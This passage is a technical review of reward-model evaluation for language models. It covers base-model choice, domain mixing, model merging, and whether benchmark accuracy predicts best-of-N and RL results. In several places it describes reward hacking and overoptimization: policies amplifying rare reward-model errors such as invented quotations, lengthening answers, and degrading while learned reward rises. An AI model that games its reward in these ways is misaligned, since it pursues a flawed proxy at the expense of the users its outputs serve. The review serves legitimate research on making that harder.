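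The shared vector doesn't guarantee a good overall score, because $w$ may still put most of its weight on verbosity. Attribute ratings also help only with the attributes they cover. HelpSteer2 has no score for whether a tool call used the right arguments, so joint training doesn't directly train the model to represent this.

### How much the base model matters

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models built on different language models. Choosing a better base model improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. Although this was the largest gain rather than a typical one, most of the methods above gained only 2 to 6 points on average. The paper also found that results on existing language-model benchmarks help predict which base models will make good reward models, so developers can narrow the choice before training.

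EnGRICH training raised the accuracy of two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, on every benchmark but left most of the differences between them in place. Before training, Qwen led Gemma by 8.2 points on RewardBench 2 but trailed it by 4.1 on WQ-Arena and 5.6 on HREF. After both were trained on the same pairs, Qwen led by 5.6 points on RewardBench 2 and trailed by 4.1 on WQ-Arena and 4.3 on HREF. The gap nearly closed only on RM-Bench, where it fell from 4.0 points to 0.5.

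A paper may therefore credit its method with accuracy that came from the base model if its new reward model uses a newer base than the older ones it is compared with. The choice of base can also affect one skill more than the average. Gemma's final average is only 1.1 points higher than Qwen's, but a developer who needs to score writing would gain about 4 points by choosing Gemma.

### Mixing domains and merging models

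Adding more domains to the training pairs is the most direct way to avoid held-out subtasks, but the benefit depends on what the data already contain. Li and colleagues trained the RC-GRPO baseline on only the 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, with a reward for agreeing with the human critiques. It averaged 65.9% with Qwen, almost the same as verdict-only training on all 60,000 pairs. With Gemma, the larger mix scored 0.8 points higher. On LitBench, the larger mix was slightly worse with Qwen, even though it included LitBench's own training pairs. HelpSteer3 already covers general, science, code and multilingual prompts, and the human critiques may have made up for having fewer pairs.

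Training on data from a narrow source can also make a reward model less accurate on other benchmarks. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the human critiques from HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on HelpSteer3 but fell by 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and 4.7 on RM-Bench. The same training improved Gemma on both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, so the effect of the data depended on the base model.

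Zeng and colleagues found that training on a mix of subjects worked better than training on mathematics alone. They kept the total amount of data the same, which is the fairest way to test mixing. The models trained on both the Tulu and Skywork collections are weaker evidence for mixing because they also had more training pairs.

Model merging adds a domain without any new preference pairs. *DogeRM* (2024) starts with a general reward model and a language model fine-tuned for a domain such as mathematics or code, both built from the same base model. It averages their parameters:

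$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{reward}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{domain}}$$

The merged model keeps the reward model's final layer. If a parameter is 0.30 in the reward model and 0.50 in the mathematics model, giving the reward model a weight $\alpha$ of 0.8 produces a merged value of 0.34. Averaging can work because the two models started from the same parameters and usually haven't moved far apart. If $\alpha$ is too low, though, the final layer receives vectors it wasn't trained to score.

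*DogeRM* reports better judgement in the added domains. This comparison keeps the preference data fixed and comes closer to testing a held-out subtask than most of the other comparisons, because the domain model learned to solve problems rather than rank solutions. The result also fits the evidence that judging depends heavily on what the underlying language model knows. *WARM* (2024) averages several reward models and reports greater reliability under distribution shift. Those models all learn from preferences, so averaging them can reduce individual errors but does not supply knowledge of a domain that none of them has.

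## Whether subtask accuracy predicts results in use

Developers measure subtask accuracy because they expect it to predict response quality once the reward model is in use. The evidence mostly supports this for best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, low accuracy suggests that results will be poor, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence that they will be good.

### Why accuracy and results can diverge

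When a policy writes five answers to a prompt, pairwise accuracy counts every pair of answers equally, whereas best-of-N keeps only the answer the reward model scores highest.

| Answer | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Model A picks the worst of the five answers because it scores that one highest, but it orders the other four correctly and so ranks six of the ten pairs correctly. Model B picks the best answer, although it ranks only five pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. With 16 answers, a model that ranked the worst one first and ordered the other 15 correctly would have a pairwise accuracy of 87.5%.

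Reinforcement learning can also make an error that is rare in the test pairs common in the trained policy. Under the policy that maximises the usual objective, the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Suppose one in 1,000 responses contains an invented quotation, and the reward model scores these responses 1 point above all the others, which score equally. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, their probability relative to the others is multiplied by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and their share of responses rises from 0.1% to about 96%. Yet only 0.2% of pairs drawn from the starting policy would contain an invented quotation, so the error could lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

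Real training usually stops well short of that maximum. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the learned reward typically keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. Razin and colleagues add that accuracy on responses from other language models may be misleading, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the policy's own responses.

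### Nine policies judged by people

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues were the first to check a reward model benchmark against full training runs judged by people. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 language models with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, taken from five existing benchmarks. Each of these prompts has 32 responses from a single language model, so the reward model has to pick out correct answers from similar ones, as it does in best-of-N sampling.

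The evaluation uses 12 metrics and 12 domains. Seven metrics and seven domains cover the human votes, and the other five of each cover the checkable prompts. The metrics include pairwise accuracy, the quality of the responses the reward model picks from sets of 32, and how closely its ranking of the 20 language models matches the voters' ranking.

To see which metrics predicted results in use, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one copy per reward model. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the response the reward model scored highest with another of the 16, then trained the copy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and three unmodified models, without knowing which model had written which response.

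The table gives each policy's Arena score and its reward model's pairwise accuracy in per cent on the checkable prompts. The last row gives each column's correlation with the Arena scores, calculated from these figures.

| Reward model | Arena score | Maths | General knowledge | Code | Precise instructions | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 79 | 77 | 68 | 62 | 59 |
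| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 71 | 68 | 62 | 57 | 55 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 73 | 67 | 44 | 64 | 55 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 68 | 62 | 74 | 62 | 55 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 71 | 66 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 70 | 64 | 52 | 61 | 57 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 63 | 54 | 59 | 54 | 53 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 62 | 57 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 65 | 70 | 49 | 63 | 57 |
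| Correlation | | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The starting model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes against it.

Mathematics is the best single predictor among the five benchmarks, as Frick and colleagues also found. But with nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, and the correlation for mathematics falls to 0.61 without Athene-RM-70B. A weakness in one subtask can matter very little. InternLM2-7B was worse than chance at judging code, but its policy came third, perhaps because few of the voters' prompts depended on code.

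Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome better than any metric on the checkable prompts. Reproducing the ranking of the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. The correlation rose to as much as 0.80 when they used accuracy in or near each reward model's weakest category of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. A gain of 0.03 with nine models is weak evidence for this, but if it is true, it is a good reason to look at the lowest subtask accuracy.

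The human votes also had an advantage as a predictor, because the test pairs and the final judgements came from users of the same website. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy can't search during training for new responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods may require different qualities in a reward model.

RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the outcome. This is partly expected, because the researchers chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench.

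### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N on a much larger scale. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in seven benchmarks from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy, and used each of 113 reward models to select the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of the responses it selected was 0.87.

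Of the six domains, factuality had the highest correlation with the results, probably because false statements can spoil an answer to almost any kind of prompt. Accuracy in mathematics predicted especially well how reward models would do at picking solutions on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on the coding benchmark HumanEval+. This fits the evidence that judging mathematics and judging code have much in common. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but none of the seven benchmarks tests the skills they measure. None tests tool use or combined capabilities either, so there is no comparable evidence that high accuracy on CrossEval's combined subtasks predicts results in use.

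The 0.87 correlation depends on the range of reward models included. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 models, and the correlation is 0.66 among the 14 that they did not deliberately train badly. The 0.87 figure may also depend on the use of a weak policy. When they tried stronger policies, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference, and results on one benchmark no longer tracked results on another. They returned to the weaker policy because it gave a clearer signal. That is reasonable for testing a benchmark, but it leaves open how well accuracy predicts best-of-N results with a strong policy.

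### RewardBench 2 and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. The table shows the range of results in each group. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of benchmarks, so their numbers are not comparable.

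| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

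A very inaccurate reward model lowered the policy's average score to 38.0 in the worst case. But among the nine matched models, a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 hardly affected the policy's performance. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning. They report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still score well. The results could therefore understate the differences between reward models.

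The three Llama-based reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and picked the best responses in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy. The mismatch between these reward models and the policy seems small, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B descend from the same base model. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't fix this, and the same pattern appeared with four other sets of benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

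Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch hurts. One possible reason is that the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely responses, which makes training slow. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen with one policy even when the same reward model separates another policy's likely responses well. In their experiments, a learned reward model could work better than the true reward if it spread the scores further apart. Malik and colleagues did not report how widely their reward models spread the scores, so it is unclear whether this explains their results.

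### Similar accuracy, different policies

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and another with RRM-32B. Both reward models write an analysis before choosing a response, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three test sets. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, and the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

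On HelpSteer3, the reasons in RRM-32B's written analyses didn't match a reference explanation for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the training runs, verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average result, depending on the test set, while the share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

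Much of that contrast comes from the one run that collapsed. The paper lists benchmark results for six runs, excluding RRM-32B. Among these, accuracy correlates with the policy's average at 0.65 to 0.81, and the stricter measure at 0.81 to 0.92. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide for these runs, but it did not predict the failure with a reward model whose reasoning was bad, which developers would particularly want to know about in advance.

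Good results in best-of-N don't guarantee good results in PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but two soon degraded the policy under PPO. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance. *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests how well reward models judge individual users' preferences, reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N performance and 0.37 with PPO performance. These were the highest correlations among the three benchmarks it compared, but they are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish them from zero.

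The effect of a better reward model can also differ between subtasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on the competition mathematics test AIME25 by about 3%, while results on code stayed within 1%. The smaller reward model also led to longer answers, a sign of reward hacking.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

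A policy can improve at mathematics without any reward for correct answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from the web (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with an answer key, or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores responses without a key.

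In the table, MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test code. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation by having an LLM judge compare the policy's answers with fixed reference answers.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
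| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

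Policies trained on chat prompts with a reward model nearly matched those trained on mathematics prompts with a verifier on MATH500 and HumanEval, though they fell short on AIME and MBPP. But policies trained with a verifier stayed far behind on open-ended conversation, whichever prompts they were trained on. Training with a reward model improved conversation, but much more with chat prompts than with mathematics prompts, whose answers have less room to differ.

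The mathematics result is limited evidence about the reward model, which rarely had to judge a mathematical answer because only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training with a verifier raised HumanEval by 24.4 points even though the training included almost no programming prompts, which suggests that much of the gain came from bringing out abilities the base model already had. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, chat training raised MATH500 by only 3.6 points and HumanEval by 1.8.

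The run with mathematics prompts and the reward model is a better test of whether that model can judge mathematics. It came within 1 point of the run with the verifier on MATH500 and within 1.8 points on AIME. But Yin and colleagues did not include a run with a deliberately poor reward model, so their results don't show how accurate the reward model's scores had to be.

They repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models from the same series, which average 74.7% and 75.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the main one. The resulting policies scored 78.6 and 80.0 on MATH500, against 79.2 with the main reward model. On Arena-Hard they scored 80.3 and 81.3, against 79.4. The policy trained with the main model had a sizeable lead over both others only on AlpacaEval 2 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 6 to 8 points on each. The other results resemble the levelling-off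 that Malik and colleagues found among decent reward models.

Llama-based reward models also succeeded with a Qwen policy, so a difference in lineage doesn't always hurt performance. The smaller reward model built on Qwen, the policy's own family, did no better overall than the two built on Llama. Yin and colleagues started from a base model with far more room to improve than Tulu 3 8B SFT, which may have hidden the harm from a mismatch.

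The open-ended gains were measured by LLM judges, whose preferences may overlap with the reward model's. Chat training with the reward model also led to longer answers, but most of its Arena-Hard lead over mathematics training with a verifier remained after adjusting for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8). On AlpacaEval 2, chat training still scored higher under a different judge, but its lead fell from 31.3 points to 13.0.

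Developers can also use the two rewards in turn. Training on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave scores of 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than the scores from either kind of training alone.

### Policies under domain shift

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained policies in one domain and tested them in another. The shifts were from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from answering questions about engineering to answering questions about cooking, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing those about violence. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred a Llama 3.1 8B policy's summaries to reference summaries. All the training used Reddit data. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response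 with others to the same prompt.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Example summaries only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Examples, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Examples, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| Examples, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specialises too much in the source domain and that GRPO is more robust, but the three preference methods did almost equally well on news. The gap between Reddit and news is smaller for GRPO because its policy was much worse on Reddit, so a developer who cared only about news would have little reason to prefer GRPO.

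Training data from the new domain made a larger difference. Karouzos and colleagues had a stronger model write news summaries and labelled these as preferred to the originals. DPO on these pairs raised the win rate on news to 78.5%, and training on the preferred summaries alone raised it to 83.4%. However, the policies' summaries became much more alike, and those of unrelated articles often opened with the same words, "The article discusses".

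These findings are about policies. DPO uses no separate reward model, and Karouzos and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the ones they trained for PPO and GRPO. In the runs above, the reward model scored Reddit summaries during training, and the policy then wrote news summaries without it. A learned tendency such as brevity can carry over to news even if the reward model would rank news summaries badly.

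The safety runs look more like a test of the reward model. A Llama policy trained using GRPO and a reward model for cybercrime preferences gave safe responses to prompts about violence 39.5% of the time. The figure was 95.6% with a reward model trained on pairs about violence that used the stronger model's responses. But the policy trained with the cybercrime reward model gave safe responses to cybercrime prompts only 43.9% of the time, so its low score on violence is not evidence that the reward model failed to transfer.
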